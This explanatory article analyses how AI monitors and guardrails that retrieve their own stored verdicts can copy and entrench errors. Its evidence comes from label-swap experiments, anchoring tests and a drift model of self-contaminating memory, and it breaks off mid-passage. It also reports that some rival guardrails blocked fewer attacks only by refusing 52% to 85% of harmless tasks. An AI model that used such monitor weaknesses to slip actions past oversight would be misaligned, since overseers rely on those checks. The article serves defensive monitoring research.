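# Self-reinforcing error in AI monitors that reuse their own past decisions

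## How a monitor with a memory of its own decisions works

An AI monitor is a model that judges the inputs, outputs or actions of another system or its users. A company might use one to check an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can send emails, query databases and run commands. The monitor decides whether each action the agent proposes is allowed. Its decision on a single case is called a verdict, and a monitor that can also stop the action is called a guardrail.

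Some monitors also have a memory of past cases. When a new case arrives, the system finds the most similar stored cases and shows them to the model as examples. If the memory holds the monitor's own unchecked verdicts, the system can retrieve a wrong one as an example, which can lead the monitor to repeat the error on a similar case and add another wrong verdict to the memory. Few researchers have tested monitors of this kind directly. Much of the evidence comes from related settings, such as agents that learn from their own past runs, models that approve or deny refunds, and models trained on labels they produced themselves.

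### Two kinds of error

A monitor can miss a violation by allowing a harmful case, or raise a false alarm by flagging or blocking a harmless one. A wrong "allow" can leak private information or authorize an unsafe action, while a wrong refusal blocks legitimate work (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026, *LiSA*). Avoiding one kind of error often means accepting more of the other. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared guardrails on the hardest attacks against an agent. The rival systems that let through fewer attacks than the paper's own did so by refusing 52% to 85% of harmless tasks.

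### The loop, step by step

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic language-model judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing to judge, C is the context supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict. The context can hold a written policy, reference answers or worked examples. A memory changes only C, not the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds.

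The system first compares the new case with every stored record and retrieves the k most similar. Each record contains the facts of one case, its label (the decision written in it) and sometimes a reason or a source. Usually k is small. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retrieves five records, and *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) retrieves one or three. GuardAgent measures similarity crudely, by edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Hassell's group and many others use embeddings, where a separate model converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.

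Next, the model receives the retrieved records in its prompt, along with the policy and the new case. Researchers call these records in-context examples. A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without additional training, but Hassell and colleagues warn that bare question-and-answer pairs tend to produce "shallow pattern mimicking."

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of such a prompt. A guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment runs out after ten minutes. The model gets the refund policy as numbered criteria, a short fact sheet on the request, and three past cases in the same format, each followed by "Decision: APPROVE" or "Decision: DENY." It returns a decision and a one-sentence reason. The past decisions are meant to help the model, but any of them may be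 wrong.

Then comes the verdict, and after it the step that closes the loop: the system may store the case and the verdict as a new record. In a monitor that stores everything it decides, the whole process comes down to two lines:

verdict = J(new case, policy, k most similar records)

new memory = old memory + (new case, verdict)

Neither line contains the correct answer. Only the policy stays the same, and the model has to interpret it again each time while also reading its own earlier interpretations.

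Retrieval adds another difficulty because similar cases can require opposite verdicts. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a monitor for agents' shell commands, cloud operations and other tool calls. A command that sends routine usage data to a company server can look almost the same as one that sends stolen data to an attacker, except for the destination. When Yang tried reusing the verdict of the most similar stored action without a fresh judgment, accuracy on such cases was only about 58%. The system therefore shows the old cases to the model and has it judge the new action.

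### A wrong "allow" that comes back

Suppose a company's policy allows customer data to leave the company only if the recipient has signed a data-protection agreement. On Monday, a marketing agent asks to email a file of customers' names and home addresses to a freelance designer who is preparing a mailing. The designer has not signed an agreement, and the request does not mention one.

The monitor retrieves three records, all correct: an "allow" for sending the same designer a draft brochure, a "block" for putting a customer list on a public web page, and an "allow" for paying a contractor's invoice. None of them is enough to decide the new request. The monitor allows it, reasoning that the recipient is a contractor working for the company. This is a missed violation. The email goes out, and the case enters the memory with its label and reason.

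On Thursday another agent asks to email a customer file, this time with phone numbers and purchase histories, to a contractor that runs a call center. Again there is no agreement. Monday's record is now the closest match because the two requests share most of their wording. The model therefore sees a nearly identical request, the label "allow," and a reason that fits the new case equally well. Suppose the model would have blocked Thursday's request based on the policy alone, but allows it with Monday's record in the prompt. The system stores that verdict too.

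When a third agent makes a similar request the following week, two of the three records the monitor retrieves are wrong. The wrong records look like two independent decisions that agree, although the first led to the second. An employee who browsed the memory would see what looks like an established practice of emailing customer files to contractors.

The error does not have to repeat, because the model still has the policy in its prompt and may follow it. Yao and colleagues raised one model's approval rate on close calls by 39 percentage points by changing only the labels on the retrieved cases, but the largest models they tested showed no such effect. False alarms can also repeat in this way. If the monitor had wrongly blocked a file meant for a contractor with a valid agreement, that record could have led it to refuse the next legitimate request. If Monday's verdict had been correct, the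 record would have helped on Thursday.

### Why designers want such a memory

People build these systems because much of the information a monitor needs is specific to the organization using it. Kim and colleagues give the example of sharing information between coworkers, which may be fine for routine coordination but wrong when it involves a client's insurance details that the recipient has no need to see. Organizations differ on such points, and nobody can write all of them down before the monitor goes into use. A general-purpose monitor will therefore be too permissive in some places and too strict in others. A record of how the organization decided earlier cases can supply the missing information.

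Retraining the model is a poor alternative to a memory here because users report mistakes only occasionally, which leaves little to train on, and because repeated training is often impractical. Attackers also change their methods faster than a fixed model can follow, which is the main concern of Choi and colleagues. A record in the memory takes effect the next time the monitor retrieves it, and a person can read it and delete it. This makes a memory easier to correct than the model's weights, as long as someone reviews the records.

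Reusing past decisions may also make a monitor more consistent. Yin and Leake (2026), in *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*, store a language model's answers to exam questions and retrieve the most relevant one when a similar question comes up. They expect this to bias the model toward its earlier solutions, making it more predictable and so easier to trust. Their experiments measured only accuracy, so the gain in consistency remains a hypothesis. Accuracy improved in several of their tests. One small model, gpt-4.1-nano, went from 83.0% to 87.4% on mathematics, but every stored answer in that setup was marked correct or incorrect. Without such marks, the same bias can lead a monitor to repeat its earlier mistakes.

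### Case-based reasoning and the missing step

Solving new problems by reusing old ones is a much older idea than the language model. It is the basis of case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that grew out of work in the 1980s. A physician who recalls a patient with the same symptoms two weeks earlier, and starts from that patient's diagnosis, reasons in this way. So does a financial consultant who advises against a loan because a past applicant was in similar trouble. Both examples come from Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, who described the method as a cycle of four steps:

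1. Retrieve the most similar past case or cases.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal: test it, and repair it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever is likely to be useful later.

A monitor with a memory follows the cycle closely, and it uses the simplest form of reuse that Aamodt and Plaza describe. In plain classification tasks, they write, a system ignores the differences between the old case and the new one and transfers the old answer. A language model can weigh those differences, but nothing requires it to.

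A self-storing monitor leaves out the third step, revision. For Aamodt and Plaza, revising means trying the solution in the real world or having a teacher evaluate it, and they call this "usually a step outside the CBR system" (CBR is case-based reasoning). The check can also be automated. CHEF, an early program that planned cooking recipes, ran each recipe through an internal model of cooking to find out whether it would fail. The check can also happen later. The result of a medical treatment may take months to appear, and the system may store the case in the meantime, but it must mark the case as not yet evaluated.

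In the contractor example, revising would mean looking up the designer in the company's register of signed agreements before storing Monday's verdict in memory. If that wasn't done, the record could at least be marked as unchecked. Without either safeguard, the cycle is only retrieve, reuse and retain, and the monitor keeps whatever reuse produced.

Some recent designs also use feedback from outside the monitor. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) describes a system in which an agent's safety instructions and its guardrail develop together. The system's memory-writing instructions make official feedback on the task the main signal and treat the guardrail's verdicts as "supporting evidence, not ground truth."

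### Who supplies the stored label

Whether a memory can feed a monitor's errors back to it depends mostly on where the labels come from, which a system's description does not always make clear. Xiang and colleagues, for instance, describe GuardAgent's memory as an archive of past use cases, but their experiments start from a few records that people wrote by hand. Other systems store something other than verdicts. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) stores the safety checks that the guardrail should run for each type of action.

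| Design | What a record holds | Who supplies the label or rule | Does the loop close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust without its filter, by Yang | An agent's action and the verdict on it | The monitor itself | Yes, fully |
| AGrail, by Luo and colleagues | An action, a safety category and the checks to run | The monitor itself, as two copies of one model | Yes, through rules |
| Membrane in live use, by Choi and colleagues | Conditions for blocking a type of request, paired with conditions for permitting a harmless lookalike | A reviewer model from a different family | Only through a second model |
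| LiSA, by Kim and colleagues | Policy statements drawn from reported mistakes, each with a recommended decision | Users who report errors (simulated in the tests) | No |
| GuardAgent as tested, by Xiang and colleagues | The agent's inputs and outputs, a plan for checking them and the code that does it | People who wrote the starting records | Not through those records |
| Critique memory, by Hassell and colleagues | A question, its correct answer and a model's critique | A labeled dataset | No |

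AgentTrust is the clearest case of a fully closed loop. Its unfiltered version stored the monitor's own verdicts directly in memory as precedents. Yang found that only about 70% of the stored verdicts were correct, and that the memory improved accuracy by two percentage points overall but could make the monitor worse on a whole category of threats. To address this, Yang stored a verdict only when a second judge agreed with it, which keeps out mistakes that only one judge makes but not those that both make.

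In AGrail, past decisions affect later ones through stored checks instead. One copy of the model retrieves the checks stored for similar actions and revises them. A second copy runs the checks, deletes those it considers redundant or wrong, and saves the rest. If it deleted a check such as "confirm that the recipient has signed an agreement," the model would start without it when reviewing the next request to email a customer file. The model can call outside tools, for example to look up a user's permissions, so some of its checks rest on outside facts, but it decides when to use those tools.

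A label from a second model falls in between. Membrane's reviewer judges each interaction without access to the benchmark's answers. It comes from a different model family than the guardrail, so it is less likely to make the same mistakes. In Membrane's first phase, before live use, the labels come from pairs of requests already known to be harmful or harmless.

Whether the second model sees the first model's decision also matters. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) refines a written list of permitted and forbidden intents and keeps no memory of cases. A stronger model labels real interactions without seeing the guardrail's decision, so it cannot simply agree with it. Independent adjudicators then settle the disagreements and examine a sample of the cases where the two models agreed, which is the only step that could reveal an error common to both.

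A small change can move a design from one group to another. If GuardAgent archived new cases as it ran, as its description suggests, its memory would fill with plans and code that it wrote itself. Yin and Leake take their correctness notes from an answer key, so their model doesn't reuse unchecked answers, but they also suggest that past answers could make a model more consistent where no feedback is available. A monitor built on that suggestion would store its own unchecked verdicts.

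## How retrieved verdicts change the next verdict

A retrieved record could change the new verdict through its facts or its label. Whoever runs the system would need to check the stored decisions for wrong labels, but the search results for misleading facts. Yao and colleagues designed their experiments on approval decisions to measure the effects of facts and labels separately.

### Changing labels and facts one at a time

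Yao's group paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the IRS's rules for waiving penalties, into short lists of criteria. They wrote 310 requests and had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decide each one four times with no past cases in the prompt. They kept the 65 requests on which its answers disagreed, so these are close calls, at least for that model.

For each request, they then wrote near-copies that differ from it in one to five fields of the fact sheet. Under the policy, some near-copies plainly deserve approval and others denial. In the hot-water case, one copy that deserves denial has the guests leaving the tap running for an hour, and one that deserves approval has no hot water at all during a winter stay. The model is given three near-copies as precedents, all deserving the same verdict. The same three can be labelled APPROVE, labelled DENY or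 left unlabelled.

This gives two measures, both in percentage points:

label effect L = approval rate with three APPROVE labels − approval rate with three DENY labels

facts contrast F = approval rate next to unlabeled approve-side cases − approval rate next to unlabeled deny-side cases

L compares identical cases and is an average over the two sides. A model that decided only from the written criteria would have an L near zero. These are DeepSeek's approval rates:

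| What the precedents' facts call for | Labeled DENY | No label | Labeled APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

Going from DENY to APPROVE adds 33.6 points in the first row and 44.6 in the second, so L is +39.1. L was positive under all nine policies. It was higher, at +53.7, under the rules of six invented organizations, which the model could not have seen in training. On those invented policies, having the model reason in writing before answering lowered L from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

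Three people who had not written the materials also judged 40 of the requests. When the labels on near-copy precedents matched their answer, DeepSeek agreed with them 20.5 points more often than it did without precedents. When the labels contradicted their answer, it agreed 18.6 points less often, so wrong labels hurt about as much as right ones helped.

### Which models follow the labels

Yao's group sent the same requests to the small, middle and large models of both the Claude and GPT families. Besides the original near-copies, the group used a second set that changes only the criterion on which the request is a close call. "Not detected" means the 95% interval includes zero.

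| Model | L, original copies | L, same-criterion copies | F, original copies | F, same-criterion copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1 (not detected) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not detected) | −3.6 (not detected) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
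| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not detected) | +2.3 (not detected) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not detected) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Four of the seven models follow the labels. The largest model in each family does not, and Sol moved slightly away from them in one of the two tests. This favors using the largest model as a monitor if the budget allows, but an average shift near zero can hide opposite shifts on individual requests. With the same-criterion copies, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approval rate on 11 requests and lowered it on 20.

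The choice of requests also favors the stronger models. All 65 were close calls for DeepSeek, whereas Sol, without any precedents, matched the human answer in 94.9% of its decisions on the annotated requests. A model that can decide a request without precedents has little need for the labels. It is unknown whether Opus and Sol would follow labels on requests that are close calls for them.

### Why unlabeled cases are not neutral

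F is negative throughout the table, meaning that a borderline request looks worse next to cases that clearly deserve approval. When the precedents included a winter stay with no hot water, DeepSeek called having only ten minutes of hot water a minor inconvenience and denied the refund all six times. When the precedents instead involved guests who had used up the hot water themselves, it approved the same request all six times.

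Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may use the approve-side cases to identify what the request lacks, which can be sensible if the missing fact matters under the rules. Or the strong cases may raise the model's standard for approval, as reading an excellent essay makes the next one seem weak. If the model were responding to facts that matter, one might expect F to differ between requests that people would approve and requests they would deny. F was about −25 points for both, so the question remains open.

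Stripping the labels from a monitor's memory would therefore remove their influence but not that of the cases themselves. Unlabeled approve-side cases lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 23.4 points compared with a search that returned nothing. The large models ignored wrong labels, but retrieved cases still hurt their performance. When Opus and Sol received correctly labeled cases from a searchable store, their agreement with the human answer fell by 19.7 and 15.4 points, respectively, compared with receiving no cases.

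The label and facts of a correct record push the next verdict in opposite directions, while those of a wrong record push it in the same direction. The first table shows that wrong precedents swayed DeepSeek more than correct ones. DeepSeek approved 76.7% of the time after seeing three cases that deserved denial but were labeled APPROVE, and only 40.0% of the time after seeing three that deserved approval and had the same label. This comparison probably overstates the danger in practice, because the wrong precedents were clear cases, and a monitor makes most of its mistakes on less clear ones, where the facts would provide less contrast.

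### Written rules and warnings

Every prompt in these experiments contained the policy and a standing instruction to apply it. Yao's group tried strengthening that instruction with one of two added sentences. A warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide the verdict lowered DeepSeek's L from 39.0 to 21.8 points. An instruction not to rely on recorded decisions at all lowered it only to 29.1. Both sentences are short and worth adding, but more than half of the effect remained with either one.

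Classification tests show a similar effect. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had language models sort political texts into categories. The models were given a codebook, which defines each category, and the most similar examples from a collection labeled by people. The researchers then swapped labels on the retrieved examples without changing the texts. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, the small model Mistral-7B's score fell from 0.774 to 0.455 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the correct definitions were still in the prompt. Removing the definitions as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.407. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B did no better on this dataset, though it lost far less on the other two datasets. Because the swaps were systematic, the test resembles a memory whose errors follow a consistent pattern more than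 one with a few stray errors.

### Earlier findings, and the importance of near-copies

Early evidence suggested that wrong labels hardly mattered. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models 16 examples each and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The models seemed to use the examples to learn the format and the possible answers, and to rely on their training for the rest.

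Unlike the records a memory retrieves, those examples were chosen at random from the training data. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with the examples most similar to the new text, and found that random labels seriously hurt performance. They called this the copying effect. To measure it at its strongest, they put the test text itself among the examples with the wrong label. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, both small models by present standards, then gave that wrong label in 73.9% and 81.7% of cases respectively.

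Model size is a poor predictor of how closely a model follows the labels in its prompt. Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed every label in the prompt and found that small models mostly kept giving the original labels, while large ones followed the reversed ones. One OpenAI model's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Training models to follow instructions made them less likely to follow the reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small open models followed reversed labels in part but never learned the reversed task. In Yao's results, by contrast, the smallest Claude and GPT models followed the labels most. One likely reason is that Wei's prompts contained no written policy, so the examples were the best available evidence of what the user wanted. In an approval decision, the policy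 is supposed to override the examples, and a more capable model may be better at applying it.

Yao's group tested the role of similarity by giving each request either its own near-copies or those of a randomly chosen request under the same policy. DeepSeek's label effect was 39.6 points when requests came with their own near-copies and 6.3 points, too small to detect, when they came with another request's. The facts contrast shrank less, from −30.3 to −16.7 points. A recorded decision thus affects the next verdict mainly when the new case closely resembles the recorded one.

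### Pockets of repeated error

A memory searches for close matches to the new request. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues put all 780 near-copies into a store with correct labels and had a keyword search pick three for each request. For 61 of the 65 requests, all three were the request's own near-copies. When they flipped every label in the store, DeepSeek's decisions moved 24.9 points toward the flipped labels. When they removed each request's own near-copies, so that the search returned the next best matches, the shift was still 15.6 points. They detected no shift in Opus or Sol.

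These shifts are smaller than L, which was 71.0 points with the full store in the same experiment. L compares three APPROVE labels with three DENY labels, whereas a search often returns a mixture. Flipping two approvals and one denial gives one approval and two denials, which is a smaller change.

Because the monitor searches by similarity, most new cases never retrieve a given wrong verdict, so it does no harm across most of the monitor's work. The few cases that resemble it retrieve it repeatedly, and its label influences those cases most. If the monitor stores its new verdicts, the copied mistakes build up in one small area of the memory, while the records around it remain correct. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) also found that the more closely a retrieved task resembled an agent's current task, the more closely the agent's output resembled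 the retrieved output.

Such a pocket is hard to detect from a random sample or from overall accuracy. Suppose the memory in the contractor example holds 10,000 records, of which 12 (about 0.1%) concern customer files sent to contractors without an agreement, all wrongly labeled "allow." A random check of 100 records would miss all 12 about nine times out of ten, and the monitor's overall accuracy would look excellent. Yet the next time an agent asks to send a customer file to such a contractor, every precedent in the monitor's prompt will probably be wrong.

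The edges of a pocket depend on what the search treats as similar, which may have little to do with the policy. A run of wrong "allow" verdicts could spread to requests that differ in important ways, and a run of correct verdicts for contractors who have agreements could affect almost identically worded requests involving contractors who don't. The search method also has large effects over time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* that ranking records by similarity instead of drawing them at random changed the rate at which wrong records took over a memory by 50 percentage points.

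### How many records, and how their labels split

With so few records in the prompt, one or two wrong ones can make up most of the evidence. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) tested the effect of wrong examples on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a fixed list. The test used easy items, which Jev got right about 92% of the time with three correct examples in the prompt. Making one of the three labels wrong lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, two by 11.4 points, and all three by 38.2 points. These results give a rough version of what Chen and colleagues call the copy function, the probability of a wrong answer given the share of retrieved records that are wrong. That probability rises slowly at first and then steeply, with the largest increase when the last correct record is replaced by a wrong one.

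Bodner also found that wrong labels did 13.2 points more harm when they all named the same option than when they were spread over several. A monitor that only allows or blocks has just one wrong answer for each case, so all wrong records of similar cases agree. Removing a correct example did 13.1 points less harm on average than giving it a wrong label, which suggests that a monitor is better off with no precedent than with a doubtful one.

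These tests used prompts with deliberately bad examples. When 30% of the labels in the whole collection were replaced with plausible but wrong ones, Jev lost 7.0 points and six other models lost 12.6 on average. When 10% were wrong, Jev lost 1.8 points and still did far better than without examples. At the 30% level, Jev lost 15.5 points on items where its confidence without examples was between 50% and 80%, compared with 5.3 points where it was above 80%. A moderate number of scattered mistakes is therefore tolerable on average, but it does the most harm on uncertain cases, where good examples would help most.

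Raising k, the number of retrieved records, helps against scattered mistakes and can make pockets worse. Assume for simplicity that the verdict always follows the majority of the retrieved labels. If 10% of the records are wrong and the mistakes are scattered at random, the chance of a wrong majority falls as k grows. In a pocket where 60% of the nearby records are wrong, it rises:

| Records retrieved (k) | Wrong majority, 10% of records wrong at random | Wrong majority, 60% wrong nearby |
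|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 68% |

On some tasks, a language model given retrieved examples comes close to simply counting their labels. Mishra and colleagues took the same retrieved examples and chose the most common label without using a language model. On two of their three datasets, this achieved 74% to 93% of the accuracy gain that Mistral got from retrieval. The language model helped most when competing labels were supported by about equally similar examples. When the examples all had the same label, the simple vote did as well or better. A larger k could in principle retrieve correct records from outside a pocket of errors, but those records are less similar, and Yao's results with near-copies of other requests suggest that the model would give them less weight. There is also little accuracy to gain from retrieving many examples, since three brought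 most of the gain on the same two datasets in Mishra's tests with Mistral.

An uneven mix of labels can cause errors even when every record is correct. Most of what a monitor reviews is harmless, so most of its records will be labeled "allow." When a new kind of violation first appears, the memory has no close match for it, and the monitor may retrieve several correct "allow" records for ordinary requests that resemble it. Designers can balance the labels in the prompt. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes tests that used past decisions by the social network Bluesky's moderation service, with ten examples for each label and ten safe posts in the prompt. But Mishra and colleagues found that retrieving examples separately for every category was usually less accurate than retrieving the nearest ones overall, because some categories contain nothing relevant to the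 new case.

### Earlier verdicts on the same case, or in the same conversation

Past verdicts can influence later ones even without retrieval. Many companies save money by sending a series of items through a single conversation, so the model sees its previous answers. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on code review, content moderation and judgments about healthy meals. The models saw each item either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges in which the answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no."

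A history of earlier answers shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as strong on items where a model's answers had varied in a fresh conversation, and a history of "no" had a larger effect than a history of "yes." Five earlier exchanges had as much effect as fifty. Even a history with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" made the models more likely to answer "no." In content moderation, where "no" meant that a comment was inappropriate, this would produce more false alarms.

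The effect is much smaller than Yao's, perhaps because the earlier items covered varied topics and were not near-copies of the new one. It is also less certain, because about 7% of the responses did not contain a clear yes or no, and under the least favorable assumption about them the effect almost disappears. The estimate for content moderation was the most sensitive to the choice of items.

A past verdict on the same case has a stronger effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one version of the prompt, they added a note that the text was a revision and gave its previous score, which was actually a random number below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when the note was included. For GPT-4.1, the share of texts that passed fell by 14.4 percentage points.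 Psychologists call this anchoring, where an initial number pulls later estimates toward itself even when it carries no information.

Their second experiment is the closest in this group to monitoring. It used 441 human-labeled messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns comply with the rules. The original classifier had been wrong on 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when the prompt contained only the message, but only 11.3% when it also included the classifier's label. For the messages the classifier had judged correctly, the experimenters supplied a wrong earlier label, and GPT-4.1 switched to that label on 10.2% of those it had got right without one.

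When a monitor reviews its own stored verdicts, it might find about half as many mistakes if the old label is in the prompt. Hiding the label requires no extra resources and works better than warning the model to ignore it. On messages that the classifier had judged correctly, telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier verdicts prevented any net loss of accuracy. In a test on graded texts, however, the same kind of warning did not reduce the bias, and asking the model to reason step by step increased it.

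### From refund requests to monitoring

Approval decisions resemble monitoring in the ways that matter most for copying past decisions. In both, a model receives written rules, a description of one case and a few earlier decisions, and returns one of two answers. Content moderators already use this arrangement. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tests models with the five most similar past decisions, with and without the written rules. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) does much the same for images, with a stored explanation for each precedent. In the system that *Case as Judge* (2026) describes, each stored case votes on new content that meets that case's own similarity threshold, so a wrong label can affect new decisions without a language model copying it.

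Yao's numbers still can't be taken as error rates for monitors, because the requests were chosen to be close calls and most of what a monitor sees is clearly harmless. Temkit found that judgments of clearly unacceptable items barely changed, and Bodner found that confident verdicts shifted much less than uncertain ones. The average monitor verdict is therefore likely to shift far less than 39 points. The concern is the small group of cases near the boundary, which are also the ones an attacker would target.

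The near-copies are artificial too. Yao's group wrote several for every request, and real records may contain no match that close. But an AI agent that performs the same kind of task all day could easily produce hundreds of almost identical actions, so a monitor of agents may have closer matches than a refund desk does. Monitors also often read long logs of commands and messages instead of a short fact sheet, which makes the facts harder to work out. Nobody in these studies measured whether that makes labels more or less persuasive.

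Finally, the experimenters flipped labels in bulk or at random, whereas a monitor's own mistakes come from the same model that later reads them. Those mistakes are likely to fall on cases that are difficult for the model, and the stored reason will be one it has already accepted once. Both would make copying more likely than in these tests, but measuring this requires letting a model write to its own memory and tracking the results over many rounds.

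## When errors in the memory grow and when they die out

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, although their models answered factual questions rather than judging cases. Each model answered the same question 150 times, and every answer was added to the memory it read the next time. The mathematics behind the experiment is short and applies to any system that stores its own output, including a monitor.

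### The drift equation

Suppose the memory holds n records and a share f of them is wrong. In each round the system retrieves k records, and the model then adds one new record. The copy function, introduced earlier, gives the chance γ(j) of a wrong new record when j of the k retrieved records are wrong. Since j varies from round to round, the overall probability of a new wrong record is an average:

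g(f) = sum over j of (chance of retrieving j wrong records) × γ(j)

Before the round, the memory had f × n wrong records. Afterwards it has f × n + g(f) on average, out of n + 1. Subtracting the old share from the new one gives the drift equation:

change in f per round ≈ (g(f) − f) / n

The share of wrong records in the memory therefore rises when new verdicts are wrong more often than the existing records, and falls when they are wrong less often. For example, if 10% of the records are wrong and the monitor errs on 6% of new cases, the share falls even though the monitor keeps adding mistakes. Because of the division by n, the share changes slowly when the memory is large.

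### A threshold for small errors

Take a memory with very few wrong records, and a model that never errs when all the retrieved records are right, so that γ(0) = 0. Nearly every prompt then contains either no wrong record or just one. The chance of one is about k × f, which gives:

g(f) ≈ k × f × γ(1)

change in f per round ≈ f × (k × γ(1) − 1) / n

The wrong share grows if γ(1) is above 1/k and shrinks if it is below. A given wrong record appears in k of every n prompts, and it must produce one wrong copy in those k prompts to keep its share of a growing memory. The threshold is 12.5% with eight retrieved records and 33% with three. A larger k lowers the threshold, but it probably also lowers γ(1), because one wrong record among eight influences the decision less than one among three.

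The paper's general formula is 1/k + r/w, where r stands for the retirement of old records and w for the number of records written per round. Every run had r = 0 and w = 1, so the formula reduces to 1/k. The other conditions also held in the main experiments. The system drew records at random, and the models almost never gave a wrong answer in more than 800 rounds with eight correct records in the prompt.

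A monitor doesn't meet that last condition, because it makes some mistakes even with perfect examples. If its base error rate is e, the same approximation gives g(f) ≈ e + k × (γ(1) − e) × f, and the drift stops at about:

f ≈ e / (1 − k × (γ(1) − e))

Error then never dies out completely. At best it settles at a multiple of the base rate, and that multiple rises steeply as γ(1) − e approaches 1/k.

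### A worked example

Suppose a monitor retrieves three records. It errs on 5% of new cases when all three are right, on 20% when one is wrong, on 80% when two are wrong and on 95% when all three are wrong. With random retrieval, the average is:

g(f) = 0.05(1 − f)³ + 0.60f(1 − f)² + 2.40f²(1 − f) + 0.95f³

| Wrong records in the memory | Wrong new verdicts | Direction of drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | Up |
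| 10% | 10.8% | Up |
| 20% | 18.7% | Down |
| 40% | 38.8% | Down |
| 50% | 50.0% | None |
| 60% | 61.2% | Up |
| 80% | 81.3% | Up |
| 90% | 89.2% | Down |
| 100% | 95.0% | Down |

The drift is zero at f = 0.127, 0.5 and 0.873. The points 0.127 and 0.873 are stable, because a memory slightly above or below either one drifts back to it. The middle point is unstable, so a memory slightly above or below 50% moves further away. A monitor that errs 5% of the time with clean examples therefore settles near 13% or 87% error, depending on its initial memory and on chance early in the run.

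The memory can have two resting points only if the copy function is steep enough that, somewhere along the curve, one more percentage point of wrong records raises the error probability by more than one percentage point. If the error probability instead rose evenly from 5% when no records are wrong to 50% when all are, the memory would have a single resting point, with about 9% of records wrong.

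The low resting point in the example is also fragile. It would disappear if one wrong record raised the error probability to 25% instead of 20%, and the share of wrong records in memory would then drift, very slowly at first, toward 88%. Since 25% is still below the 1/k threshold, which is 33% for three records, a monitor with a base error rate can be below the threshold and still end up with mostly wrong records.

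The drift can take a long time to show. If the monitor in the example starts with 1,000 correct records, the share of wrong records gets halfway to 13% only when the memory holds about 7,300 records. A low error rate in the first months is therefore weak evidence about what share of the records will be wrong in the long run.

### How bad it can get

In a memory that never deletes anything, the correct records from the start remain forever. This sets a ceiling on the wrong share:

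f ≤ 1 − (correct records at the start) / n

Chen and colleagues began their harshest runs with ten records, only one of them correct, and then added 150 answers. At most 159 of the 160 final records, or 99.4%, could therefore be wrong, and several runs came within one or two records of that limit.

Such a memory still contains the correct answer, and a random search finds it fairly often. If 90% of the records are wrong and the system draws eight at random, at least one is right 57% of the time. Chen's group put the same questions to four small models eight times each, with a fresh draw every time, using memories in which at least half the records were wrong. The share of questions with at least one right answer in eight tries was 38 percentage points higher than the share answered correctly in a single try. Judging a case several times with different precedents could expose a contaminated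 memory, because the verdicts would differ. This would not work if the search returned the same precedents every time.

### Models writing their own memories

In most experiments, Chen's group used invented facts, such as the revenue of a company called Baldrix Holdings. The wrong version differed from the right one by a single digit. Each memory started with ten records on one topic, either one or nine of them wrong. In each round, the system drew eight records at random, asked the model an ordinary question without warning it of possible errors, and stored the answer.

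The researchers ran five open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on 44 topics each, starting each run with nine out of ten records in memory wrong. Of the 220 runs, 39 ended with at most 31% of records wrong, and 173 ended with more than 51% wrong, an outcome called capture. Only eight ended in between, compared with about 45 if the results had been spread evenly over the same range. The final share of wrong records averaged 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of that average.

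Two runs of Gemma 3 27B on different topics show both outcomes. In each run, seven of the first eight retrieved records were wrong. In one, the model still gave the right answer, did so in 148 of the 150 rounds, and finished with 7% wrong records. In the other, it copied the majority, gave the same wrong answer 146 times, and finished with its share of wrong records at the ceiling.

The copy functions that the researchers measured during these runs were steep:

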